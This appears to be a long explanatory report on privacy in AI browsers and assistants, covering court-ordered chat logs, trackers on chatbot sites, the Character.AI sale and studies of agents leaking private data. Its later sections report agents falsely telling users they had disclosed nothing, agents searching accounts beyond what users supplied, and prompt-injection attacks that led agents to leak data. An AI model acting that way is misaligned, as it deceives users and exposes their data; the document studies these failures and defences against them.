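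OpenAI has since used the sample in its own defence. In a brief of 23 October, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), it reports that its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations. That is about one in 830,000. The publishers object that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 2 November on whether the training was lawful.

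### Users' privacy against the publishers' evidence

OpenAI's best argument was that users who had no part in the case had no opportunity to defend their information. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, an article critical of the ruling, quotes this complaint. The publishers had refused to hand over their own employees' chats because those might contain sensitive information, but it is hard to see why a reporter's prompts deserve more protection than a patient's.

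OpenAI also proposed alternatives, according to its post *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). It offered targeted searches for chats that might contain text from the Times, along with general figures on how people in the sample had used ChatGPT. OpenAI concedes in the post that only the Times' outside lawyers and their hired consultants would be able to see the conversations, and that they could not publish them. That is a real limit, but strangers could still read the conversations.

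The publishers had a good reason to want chats that seemed irrelevant. To work out how often ChatGPT copies articles, an expert needs to know how many conversations contain no copying, and the other side can't check the figure without access to both kinds. OpenAI's "24 in 20 million" figure depends on the whole sample. Without the full sample, the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search to find every case, and they were unwilling to do so. An independent expert could perhaps have run the searches and reported the counts, so that neither side's lawyers had to read strangers' chats.

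In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont criticizes OpenAI's position as a whole, arguing that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. That is too strong, because some people want a chat history. But the exemption for zero data retention customers supports his basic point, since the court could not make OpenAI produce data it had never kept.

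These orders concerned chats, not browsing data from an AI browser. The sample ends in November 2024, eleven months before OpenAI launched Atlas, and the general duty to preserve deleted chats ended a month before the launch. Some of the conversations must contain text that users copied from web pages. If a court ordered a similar sample today, it could also include account pages and screenshots that an AI browser had added. Based on the chat rulings, judges would probably treat these as part of the conversation, but users would have a stronger objection if a page were full of other people's emails.

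### Legal privilege

In US law, attorney-client privilege keeps confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer out of evidence when their purpose is legal advice. An AI assistant isn't a lawyer, so a question about child custody typed into a browser's side panel doesn't easily qualify, even if the answer resembles legal advice. It is also hard to call the conversation confidential if the vendor's terms allow its staff to read it.

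The separate work-product doctrine may offer more protection. It covers material prepared for a lawsuit, and the federal rules mention material prepared by the party as well as by the party's lawyer. Someone who uses an assistant to organise the facts before a hearing could argue that the chat is no different from private notes. An opponent could answer that the doctrine exists mainly to protect lawyers' thinking and doesn't cover a person who consults a chatbot on their own initiative. Showing work product to an outsider usually ends the protection only if it makes the opponent much more likely to see it, so using a vendor's server matters less here than for attorney-client privilege.

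An AI browser can also put existing privileged documents at risk. If a client asks it to summarize an email from a lawyer, the browser sends the lawyer's advice to the vendor. The other side could then argue that the client gave up the privilege by disclosing the email. The client would reply that an email provider also handles the message without ending the privilege. This reply is more convincing if the vendor's contract rules out training and human review.

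### Researching a divorce

Suppose a married person asks an AI browser how courts divide a pension, and shares two other open tabs with the assistant, a bank account and a law firm's booking page. The answer mentions the bank balance and suggests questions for the first appointment. The table shows what each side could seek under the general rules above, though family courts differ from state to state.

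| Who holds the record | What it may contain | What the spouse's lawyer could seek | What police could seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, on their device | History, downloads and browser memories | Relevant files from the person; in some cases, an expert's copy of the device | The device's contents, with a warrant |
| The bank | Balances, payments and sign-in times | Statements, with a subpoena | Account records, usually with a subpoena |
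| The law firm | The appointment and any messages | Very little, because of privilege | Very little, for the same reason |
| The AI vendor | The chat, any screenshots and account details | Account details, with a subpoena; the chat itself normally comes from the person | Account details with a subpoena; the chat with a warrant |

In a divorce, the police column matters only if one spouse accuses the other of a crime, such as threats or fraud. The opposing lawyer has the easier option of asking the person for all conversations about money or the marriage. A judge could exclude chats about unrelated matters, such as a sore knee, but the pension chat is plainly relevant.

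The bank has no record of the person's legal questions, and the law firm may not know the balance, but the assistant's answer records both in one dated document. That document could show that the person was planning to leave months before telling the spouse. Clearing the browser's history wouldn't remove it from the vendor's account, as the Atlas example showed.

Deleting the chat could make matters worse, because once people expect a lawsuit, they must keep relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise them for destroying it. Someone who had routinely deleted chats before any dispute was likely would be in a much better position.

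Lawyers and police have long used browsing histories as evidence, so they have reason to ask for an assistant's records too. How much more they get than a browsing history depends on what the vendor stores. With a cloud browser, for example, police with a warrant could ask the vendor for the user's signed-in sessions as well as the chat. The vendor could object that using a session to open the user's bank account goes beyond searching the vendor's own records.

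### Data stored in another country

Storing data in Europe doesn't keep it from US authorities. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails it kept in Ireland. The law requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its possession or control, wherever the servers are. Processing browsing data only in Frankfurt may reduce some risks, but a valid US warrant can still compel an American vendor to produce the data. Some protected hardware could leave a vendor in any country with no readable data to hand over.

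A provider can ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act's procedure for this applies only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and the foreign country has a suitable agreement with the US government. In other cases, the judge may weigh the two countries' interests under older legal principles.

The agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia also let investigators there send some orders for data directly to American companies instead of going through the US government, which can take many months. The investigators can't use the agreements to target Americans or people in the United States.

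The CLOUD Act uses the 1986 law's definitions of a provider, so it is also unclear whether it covers AI assistants. This may matter little in practice, because US courts can also order a company in a lawsuit to produce documents it controls abroad. Because of an American civil case, OpenAI had to keep chats that European ChatGPT users had deleted from May to September 2025. It could resume deleting them only because the publishers agreed.

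## How could stored data reach people outside the company?

A vendor can oppose a court order, and its users may read about the case in the news. Data can also reach outsiders without a court order, through tracking code on an assistant's website, a shared link, a browser extension, a break-in or the sale of the company. Most documented cases involve chats rather than pages from a browser, but they matter for AI browsers because vendors often store answers about web pages as chats.

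### Chat titles and tracking code

Assistants' websites contain much of the same advertising and analytics code as other commercial sites. This code usually reports the address and title of each page a person opens. On an assistant's website, that title summarises the conversation. When asked about the first signs of Parkinson's, xAI's assistant Grok titled the conversation "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms", according to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026). *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of chatbot websites, traces many leaks to this routine collection of page titles, which suggests that the leaks are often unintentional.

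The most detailed measurements come from IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a September 2026 manuscript by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, tested nine assistants on the web and eight of them as Android apps. The nine were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral.

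Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, describes how the researchers asked each assistant health questions in Spain in May 2026 and recorded the traffic from Chrome and from an Android phone. They varied the account type (guest, free or paid) and the response to the cookie banner (ignore, refuse or accept), and tested chats with and without sharing. They analysed each combination only once because pilot runs had given the same result every time.

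All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations. Six of the web versions and three of the apps also sent out part of the conversation. The table lists the main examples from MacSouverain's account, Genbeta's *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* (2026) and Cornelißen's *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (2026).

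| Service | What it sent | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | The chat's address and title | Meta, TikTok, X and Google |
| Grok, shared chats | Also the user's latest question and a picture of the chat | Meta and TikTok (the picture went only to TikTok) |
| Perplexity | The chat's address and the user's email address | Datadog, which monitors software performance |
| Perplexity's Android app, used as a guest | The text the user typed | Wingify, which tests versions of a product |
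| Claude | The chat's address and the user's email address | Intercom, which runs customer-support windows |
| Le Chat | The chat's address and title, and the user's email address | Intercom |
| ChatGPT | An identifier that is enough to rebuild the chat's address | Datadog |
| Gemini | The chat's title | Google Analytics |

The Gemini row is less serious than it looks, because a Gemini title sent to Google Analytics stayed within Google. The researchers counted Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's tracking services as third parties even when the same company made the assistant.

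Grok's shared chats were the worst case. When someone opened one and accepted cookies, that choice sent the chat's title and the original user's latest question to Meta and TikTok. TikTok also received an image that could show part of the conversation, and in the researchers' example it showed a question about a biopsy result.

Some services also sent hashed email addresses, which are scrambled into a fixed code. Hashing gives little protection here because an advertising company that already knows someone's email address can scramble it the same way, match the codes and connect the chat to its existing profile of that person.

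The study *Tracking Conversations* tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and found that 17 shared information with at least one third party. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the full text of the conversation to a Microsoft service.

All this evidence comes from the assistants' own websites and apps, and a browser's side panel may contain different tracking code. The clearest case involving browsing data still comes from the extension audit by Vekaria and colleagues, in which Harpa and MaxAI sent the addresses of visited pages to Mixpanel.

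### Whether trackers can read the chats

A chat's address reveals little if only the chat's owner can open it. ndurner's *LeakyLM* argues that IMDEA's preliminary May report on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity therefore made the problem sound worse than its evidence supported for ChatGPT and Claude. A tracker could use an address to access the conversation only with Grok and some Perplexity settings, according to ndurner.

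That criticism seems fair. But a support company that has both a person's email address and a chat's web address can still tell that the person opened that conversation. The title can also reveal what a chat is about, even if the chat itself is locked.

Anyone with the address of a Grok chat could open it unless the user had changed the setting. The researchers put test links inside Grok conversations and recorded 70 visits from 14 countries. Something must have read the chats to find those links, but the count doesn't show who or what. Some visits may have come from xAI's own software, since Perplexity repeatedly opened test links in its users' chats, even when the prompt told it not to. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that the researchers have no evidence that advertising companies read the conversations.

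### Refusing cookies, and the vendors' replies

Refusing non-essential cookies helps, but it doesn't stop most third-party trackers. According to Genbeta, 77.3% of the transmissions of user identifiers from the web versions happened only after the researchers accepted these cookies. Yet 80.8% of the third-party trackers stayed active when the researchers refused them. The figures are compatible because a tracker can keep running but receive less information.

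The effect of refusing cookies depends on the service. On the web, refusing them stopped Grok from sending the user's own chats to trackers. With Claude, it stopped data from going to Datadog and stopped a relay that passed events from Anthropic's servers to 11 advertising platforms. Data still went to Intercom, because Anthropic classed Intercom's cookies as necessary. Perplexity kept sending chat addresses and email addresses to Datadog after users refused, and Le Chat didn't let users refuse cookies.

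Paying for an account made almost no difference. The researchers left out business plans, so the results don't show whether an employer's contract would help.

Ad blockers can stop code in the browser from contacting a known tracker, but they can't detect a vendor's server forwarding the same data later. Grok and Claude both forwarded data this way after a user accepted cookies.

The vendors have said little in response. The researchers told xAI about their findings on 17 April 2026 and had received no answer by the time of the September manuscript. Grok's links were still public on 10 September. Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta on 3 April, possibly because of a US lawsuit. Co-author Guillermo Suárez-Tangil complained in a May press release, IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), that privacy policies never made clear that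 the shared data included users' conversations. OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its policy on 15 August, but the researchers don't know whether their work prompted it.

### Public share links

All nine assistants let a user create a link to a conversation, and anyone with the link can read it without signing in. Cornelißen reports that the shared pages together contained code from nine outside companies, which could see the entire conversation. Perplexity also made every guest's conversation public by default, even if the guest had not shared it.

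A friend who receives a share link can forward it, and a search engine may find it, even though the sender may think of it as a message to one person. In July 2026, shared Claude chats turned up in Google's results. Outsiders can also collect shared conversations in bulk. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) did this for *Chatbot Confessions*, a study of the private information in such conversations.

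Sharing a chat with a browser assistant can expose earlier answers on unrelated topics. Suppose a patient asks about a hospital bill, then asks about train times in the same chat and shares it with a friend to pass on the timetable. The friend might also be able to read the answer about the bill. Starting a new chat for the train questions would avoid this.

### Extensions that copy conversations

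A browser extension with permission to read every website can copy conversations from an assistant's website. The vendor's deletion rules don't apply to the extension owner's copy.

In December 2025, people learned that several browser extensions had been copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Genbeta. An extension with the same permission could also read an open bank page.

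A safe extension can become dangerous after it is sold. Browsers normally update extensions automatically, so a new owner can send code that copies users' data to everyone who has already installed the extension. Chrome asks users to approve an update that requires broader permissions, but an extension that can already read every website may not need them. An AI assistant is attractive to a buyer who plans to do this because users expect it to read their pages and send data to a server.

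### Break-ins at vendors and their suppliers

Many assistants are wrappers, apps that add their own interface, accounts and storage to another company's model, so an intruder can reach stored conversations without breaking into the company that runs the model. *That AI you confide in may be an open book*, an audit of AI companion apps by the mobile security firm Oversecured, found flaws in the wrappers rather than in the underlying models. One flaw would let a malicious app on the same phone read the user's conversation history or insert fake messages into it.

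Oversecured found weaknesses but no evidence that anyone had exploited them, and it has a commercial interest in publicizing them. But the problem also applies to browser extensions. Nine of the ten extensions that Vekaria and colleagues audited sent requests to their own servers first, so a user who trusts a large AI company may also be relying on a much smaller company to protect the same page.

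AI companies' suppliers also hold user data. If thieves broke into Intercom, a supplier to Mistral, they might find Le Chat users' email addresses alongside the titles of their conversations, without having to breach Mistral's servers. Deleting a chat at Mistral would not necessarily delete Intercom's copy of the title. The thieves wouldn't have the full conversations, but a title like "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms" next to someone's email address could be enough to harm that person.

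### Why browsing context can be worse to lose than a password

A stolen hospital bill could still embarrass the patient, or make a fraudulent phone call more convincing, ten years later. The patient can't replace a diagnosis the way a user can replace a leaked password.

Browsing context also contains information about people who never used the product, such as the colleagues in a summarised email thread. The vendor may have no way to warn them after a breach, because they don't have accounts with it. A leaked password list mostly affects the service's own users, and the service knows how to reach them.

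If thieves also obtain session cookies, they may be able to act as the user without a password or security code. This risk is greatest with a cloud browser, because a thief who breaks into the vendor's servers could find the sessions there. Changing the password ends existing sessions on many websites but not all, so the user should also sign out of every device.

A stolen password can still let a thief empty an account the same day. Most stolen pages are useful only to someone who takes the trouble to read them, but language models have greatly reduced the work that takes.

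### How retention changes the size of a breach

Suppose someone has four conversations a day with a browser assistant, and a thief copies everything the vendor has stored. If the vendor deletes chats after three days, the thief gets

4 × 3 = 12 conversations.

If the vendor keeps them for 18 months, or about 548 days, the thief gets

4 × 548 = 2,192 conversations.

That is about 183 times as many from the same break-in. But thieves may stay in a system for weeks before anyone notices, copying new conversations as they arrive. The number of exposed conversations is then

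conversations per day × (days kept + days the thief stays).

The table compares a thief who copies the stored data once with one who keeps access for 60 days. In the last row, the account was three years old when the thief got in.

| How long the vendor keeps chats | Thief copies the store once | Thief stays for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12 | 252 |
| 30 days | 120 | 360 |
| 18 months | 2,192 | 2,432 |
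| Until the user deletes them, which never happens | 4,380 | 4,620 |

If an intruder stays in the system, three-day retention reduces the loss by a factor of about 10 instead of 183. Short retention therefore works best if the vendor also detects intruders quickly.

Most conversations are probably harmless, so counting them doesn't fully measure the benefit of shorter retention. Suppose the same person asks one very private question a year, on a random day. With three-day retention, the chance that a thief who copies the store once finds this year's question is 3/365, or about 0.8%. With 30 days it is about 8%, and with 18 months the thief is certain to find it. If the thief keeps access for 60 days, the chance is 63/365, or about 17%, even with three-day retention.

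Long retention also exposes people who have stopped using the product. If someone tried an assistant for a week and left a year ago, the company would still have all of that week's data under the 18-month rule, but would have deleted it long ago under the three-day rule.

### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also pass on its users' records by selling its business. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months, and TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that the platform stores every exchange on its servers. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell the platform, including the chats.

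According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a group of attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, told the court on 14 October that any sale would have to address safety and privacy problems. They did not yet object, but reserved the right to. In late November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject the planned sale.

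In *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), Bot Mutiny describes data it believed was for sale, covering more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included chat histories linked to users' profiles, network addresses, and risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some people had discussed personal matters with characters that posed as therapists or doctors, and some chats were sexually explicit.

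Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information, but such a promise doesn't always prevent a sale in bankruptcy. A US court can approve a transfer that conflicts with a company's policy after appointing an independent ombudsman to examine the privacy risks and holding a hearing. The judge has to consider the users' interests, but creditors also want to be repaid, and the chats may be among the company's most valuable remaining assets.

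The attorneys general also had reason to worry that the data would go to a company with no record of protecting it. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the only bidder named before the auction had been set up a day before Character.AI chose it.

The company set the auction for 1 December 2026. A court could attach conditions to a sale, such as excluding the accounts and data of people under 18.

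That condition would protect minors who gave their real age, but probably not those who had registered as adults. Adults' chats, including those with the "therapist" characters, could still go to the buyer. The case involves chats rather than browsing data, but if an AI browser company failed, its stored screenshots and summaries of users' browsing could be up for sale too.

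## Can the agent itself pass private data to other websites?

An agent can give private data to another website while it works, even if the vendor deletes everything afterwards. Theft and sale, by contrast, can only expose data the vendor has stored. The agent might type a private fact into a form, or click a link that only someone in the user's situation would choose. A malicious page can also trick it into revealing private data.

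### The rule that keeps websites apart

Web browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a basic rule that stops code from one website from reading data that belongs to another. For example, a shop's code can't read the bank page in the next tab. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol (such as http or https), host name and port number. Two pages have the same origin only if all three match, so the http and https versions of a page have different origins.

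The same-origin policy restricts a web page's code, but it doesn't stop a user from copying an order number from a shop and pasting it into a message. An agent reads and types the way a user does, so the policy doesn't stop it either. After the agent reads a bank page, the balance stays in its interaction history, and it can type that balance into a form on another site.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* measured how often agents pass private data to other sites, using imitation websites. Ten kinds held private data, such as banking and pharmacy pages, and five let other people read what the agent might write, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The researchers saw no leaks when agents visited a private page and then a harmless public one. Agents leaked data every time when a private page appeared in a frame inside another site's page and the user asked them to write a summary of everything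 in a text box on the outer page. But the user had nearly asked for the leak, so this result is weak evidence about everyday use.

Agents did much worse when the second page contained malicious instructions. Atlas leaked the targeted data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 92 of 150.

The researchers propose a system called SOPGuard to restore the rule for agents. When an agent reads a prescription on a pharmacy's website, SOPGuard labels the text with the pharmacy's origin. If the agent summarises the prescription, the summary gets the same label. If the agent then tries to type the summary into Reddit, SOPGuard stops it and asks the user for approval. In the open-source browser BrowserOS, SOPGuard eliminated the leaks in the main tests and made tasks take about 2% to 6% longer.

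SOPGuard relies on a model to work out which earlier pages a new sentence draws on. GPT-5.4 did this well, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini made more mistakes, and attacks aimed at this step succeeded slightly more often. Users may also start approving requests without reading them. Most importantly, SOPGuard checks the text an agent types but not what it clicks.

### What a click tells a shop

*SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person with type 2 diabetes who asks an agent to find affordable glucose test strips. The agent also has access to messages that mention the person's divorce. The shop needs to know about the test strips, but not about the divorce.

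| What the agent does | What the shop can record | What the shop can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Types "glucose test strips" | The search | The customer, or someone close to them, probably has diabetes |
| Clicks a "Recently Divorced" filter | The chosen filter | The customer is probably divorced |
| Scrolls through party supplies for single mothers | The section and the scrolling | The customer is probably a single mother |

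The agent never typed anything about the divorce. If the customer is signed in, the shop can add the inference to their account and use it long after the test strips arrive.

This filter is an illustration, and many real leaks are milder. In one test persona, the user mentions liking Bluetooth devices, which is irrelevant to a request for cheap strips that work with a standard meter. Roh and colleagues compared the agents' search queries and found that the models left out unnecessary health details but often included lifestyle preferences.

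The researchers ran 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay websites. Each task included details about an invented person, only some of which were relevant to the task. They tried every task with each of three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) in each of two programs that let a model control a browser (Browser Use and AutoGen), for 1,080 runs in total. Another model then checked each step for leaks.

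Their headline finding is that agents leak about five times as much through behaviour as through text. It comes from GPT-4o with Browser Use on Amazon, which produced 905 leaks through actions such as clicks and 182 through typing. On eBay, the same combination leaked more through typing, by 58 to 28. Adding up the results for all models, programs and sites gives

3,306 / 949 ≈ 3.5.

These figures count only direct references to a private detail. Including hints lowers the Amazon ratio from five to less than two (950 to 507), because GPT-4o often typed phrases from which a shop could infer something. The fivefold difference is therefore not a general rule, though a filter that checks only typed text would still miss a large share of the leaks. The counts are approximate because the model used to detect leaks had access to the agent's private notes, which a shop doesn't.

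In a small test with 13 invented people, Roh and colleagues told agents not to use irrelevant information, and the leak rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suspect the instruction drew the model's attention to that information. Agents completed more tasks when the researchers removed the irrelevant information beforehand.

### When the user asks the agent to keep a secret

Newer models have the same problem. *AGENTTELL* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. In each test, the agent learned something private on one website and then did a task on another. The user had told the agent not to reveal their other accounts or personal details to any website.

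In one test, the agent reads a trade union's member list and then registers the user for a community event. The event's website lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or without one. Both routes work equally well, but agents that had read the list chose the union in 90.3% of sessions. The organiser could then learn about the user's membership from its ordinary access log.

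Across all 20 kinds of secret, agents gave the secret away in 61.1% of the 7,630 sessions in which they knew one. They rarely chose the same options by chance. When the user's secret matched a different option on the page, they picked a given option only 1.2% of the time. Suppose a page lists four organisations and the user is equally likely to belong to any of them. At these average rates, the chance that a clicked organisation is the right one is

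0.611 / (0.611 + 3 × 0.012) ≈ 94%.

Before the click, the website would have had a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

Agents also gave users false reassurance. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent stated in its final message that it hadn't disclosed any personal or account information. In one case, Claude opened a help guide for Premium customers and then assured the user that it had used the plan's name only "internally", but the website's log showed which guide it had opened. Such assurances make leaks harder to notice, because the agent's message may be all the user reads.

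Some agents noted that they had to protect the information but didn't treat the click as a disclosure. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it wouldn't share what it had learned, but it still revealed the secret in 56.7% of those sessions.

The agents rarely revealed a user's bank or health provider, and usually chose to enter health details manually instead of importing them from a named provider. They were much worse at hiding a user's occupation or subscription plan.

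The tests used simple, invented websites, and the software kept the agent's full history between sites. A product that clears or shortens the history might leak less. Some users might want the agent to use their private data, for example to find resources for their profession. But the instruction in these tests was explicit, and the agent could have completed each task without revealing any private data.

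### What a series of clicks can reveal

A website can learn more from several of an agent's choices than from one click. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* with four agents that search the web, including OpenAI's Codex. An attacker who got an agent to visit a website they controlled could work out much of the user's original question from the links the agent chose, without the agent sending the question itself.

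The researchers scored the attack from 0 to 1, where 1 means it recovered every idea in the question and added no wrong ones. It averaged 0.89 on 500 questions from public forums. In longer conversations with 26 invented people, it scored 0.80 for recovering details about the user. Four existing defences barely changed the results because they check for suspicious instructions or private text, and the agent was only following links.

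Liang and colleagues' own defence reduced both scores to 0.39. The agent downloads a set of pages that doesn't depend on the user's private information, then chooses among them without the website seeing its choice. This suits reading but would be harder to apply to booking a flight, because the agent has to tell the website which flight the user wants.

### Forms that ask for more than the user provided

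Agents also reveal private data when they try too hard to finish a form. Suppose a user wants to return a product and gives the agent the product's name, the purchase date and the reason for the return. The shop's form also asks for the order number. A person might leave the field blank, but an agent signed in to the user's account may search through old orders, addresses and payment records. It can then enter some of what it finds in optional fields.

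*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three browser agents, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would disclose private data in job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The forms asked for something the user hadn't provided and encouraged the agent to add optional details. The paper reports an average unauthorised disclosure score of about 37%. This score measures how much sensitive information agents put into forms they completed successfully, not the share of sessions with a leak.

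About half of that score concerns other people, such as a traveller's companions or a job applicant's references. They may never have used the agent or the website, and the user didn't choose to share their details.

The results varied widely between tasks. In the job application task, several models invented an email address instead of searching for the real one, which protected the user's privacy but ruined the application. When the user provided everything the form required and the form didn't encourage extra details, the agents disclosed nothing they shouldn't have.

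Cheong and colleagues also tried a separate model that checks the form just before submission and clears optional fields the user's information doesn't support. This cut both kinds of disclosure by more than 96% without reducing the number of completed tasks. But the model can't safely clear a required field, and it acts only after the agent has read the extra records, so with cloud inference the vendor has already received them.

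### Prompt injection

An attacker can also deliberately make the agent pass on private data through prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text on a page for its user's instructions. The attacker doesn't need to break into the browser, because the agent already has access to the user's accounts.

A browser tracks where each part of a page came from and what it can do, so it doesn't treat an advertisement on a shop's page like the shop's own checkout button. Iqbal (2026) argues in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that agents lose this information because they turn the whole page into plain text or a picture. Iqbal also notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

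Vendors have made progress, though. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the safety report for two later Anthropic models, also describes improved resistance, but its summary gives no rate.

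Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't establish that the risk is zero. If each scenario were an independent trial, an attack that worked 2.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing every time:

0.977^129 ≈ 0.05.

Real attackers can also change their methods after a vendor publishes its results. The result can't be compared directly with the much higher rates for Atlas and Comet, because the tests used different models, safeguards and attacks.

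Google describes Chrome's safeguards but doesn't give a success rate for attacks. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Chrome limits each task to relevant websites. A separate model checks whether each action serves the user's goal, without seeing the page content that might mislead it. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before purchases and messages. The full design keeps one list of sites the agent can read and another of sites where it can also act, but the first version tracked only the second list.

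Chrome's design also hides frames that come from unrelated websites. Iqbal points out that this does not hide material another company's code writes directly into the main page. On real webpages, the browser's usual records wrongly listed 58.7% of other companies' elements as the site's own.

Iqbal's alternative records who created each element on a page and shows the model one element at a time, so an advertisement can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button. In tests on 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past the planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent. Those attacks could only trigger a request for the user's approval. The design disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks, and the tests didn't cover attacks that span several pages.

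These safeguards are less suited to accidental leaks. Registering through the union serves the user's goal on a relevant website, so Chrome's checks would probably allow it. To prevent the leak, the software would have to assess what the website's operator could infer from the click.

### Why running the model locally doesn't solve this

Running the model on the user's own computer can keep pages away from the AI vendor, but an event organiser still sees which registration button the agent clicks. Qwen3-VL, which anyone can download, had the lowest average leak score in tests by Shahriar and colleagues, but it was still 53.4 percentage points more likely to choose the option that matched a secret when it had been given that secret.

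Models small enough to run on a laptop may also be easier to trick. In the same-origin tests with malicious Reddit pages, BrowserOS leaked data in 47% to 77% of runs with GPT-5.4-mini, depending on the type of private page, and in 3% to 42% with the larger GPT-5.4. Neither model ran locally, but the difference is a reason for caution about using small local models.

The accounts an agent can reach matter more than where its model runs. A local agent in the user's everyday browser may have access to their email, bank and pharmacy accounts, while a cloud browser has access only to the accounts the user has signed in to there. A separate browser profile with only the necessary accounts would limit a local agent in the same way. Starting a new session for each unrelated task also helps, if the software doesn't carry over memories from earlier sessions.

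## Can the work be done on the device, or with less data?

If the model runs on the user's computer, the vendor doesn't need to receive the page, so it has no copy to store, train on, give to a court or lose. Small models can now answer many questions about a page this way. They are still much worse than cloud models at long tasks across several websites, so most products split the work between the device and a server. When a browser uses a server, it can also send less data.

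### What a model needs from a laptop

To fit a model on a laptop, developers usually store each of its parameters in 4 bits (half a byte) instead of 16, which costs some accuracy. A model with 4 billion parameters then takes up about

4,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 2 GB.

The page needs memory too. While a model writes its answer, it keeps intermediate results for every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to process the whole page again for each new word. The size of this cache is

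tokens × layers in the model × bytes per token per layer.

*Transformer-FSQ* (2026) reports that the formula matched the memory a small model actually set aside, to the byte.

*LogToPersona* (2026), a benchmark for predicting what a user is like from activity logs, gives figures for an input of 29,700 tokens. With Qwen3-4B, a small model anyone can download, the cache took 4.1 GB, nearly twice as much as the model. A page of 10,000 tokens would need about a third of that:

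4.1 GB × 10,000 / 29,700 ≈ 1.4 GB.

| Model at 4-bit precision | Model alone | With one 10,000-token page | With 29,700 tokens, or about three such pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (small) | 2.2 GB | 3.6 GB | 6.3 GB |
| Ministral-3-8B (mid-sized) | 4.7 GB | 6.0 GB | 8.6 GB |

A laptop with 16 GB of memory can run any of these models, but 8 GB may be tight because the operating system and the browser need memory too. Larger models soon need more memory than an ordinary laptop has. According to Google's guide to its downloadable Gemma 4 models, the 31-billion-parameter version needs about 17.5 GB at 4-bit precision, not counting the memory needed to process any input.

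Reducing a model's input frees memory that can be used to run a better model. In *LogToPersona*, an 8-billion-parameter model with filtered logs used slightly less memory than the 4-billion-parameter model with the full logs, and scored 76.8 compared with the smaller model's 69.8.

Speed is a bigger obstacle on older machines. *As We May Search* (2026) ran small models on a laptop with Apple's 2020 M1 chip. Gemma 4 E4B typically took 10.5 seconds to answer a question from five short passages, while a cloud model took 0.9 seconds.

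The battery matters less for a single question than for an agent. Suppose the laptop draws an extra 20 watts for 10 seconds at each step. A 20-step task would use

20 W × 200 s = 4,000 joules ≈ 1.1 watt-hours,

or about 2% of a 60 watt-hour battery. A user might not notice one such task, but would notice an agent that worked all afternoon.

### How well local models do

*As We May Search* tested models on answering questions from a few passages, which is close to what a browser assistant does with an open page. The best local model's answers contained the correct one 56% of the time, against 60% for GPT-4o mini, though that was a small, cheap cloud model even in 2024. The choice of local model matters a lot, since Gemma 4 E4B managed only 10% in the same test.

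There is less direct evidence on summaries. In ratings Apple published in June 2026, people preferred its new 3-billion-parameter on-device model on 45.6% of prompts and the previous one on 23.3%. Apple didn't publish a comparison between the on-device model and its cloud models.

There are better comparisons for web tasks. *Fara1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues) describes three Microsoft models built to operate a browser, whose weights have been public since July 2026. The table compares small models with cloud models on three tests.

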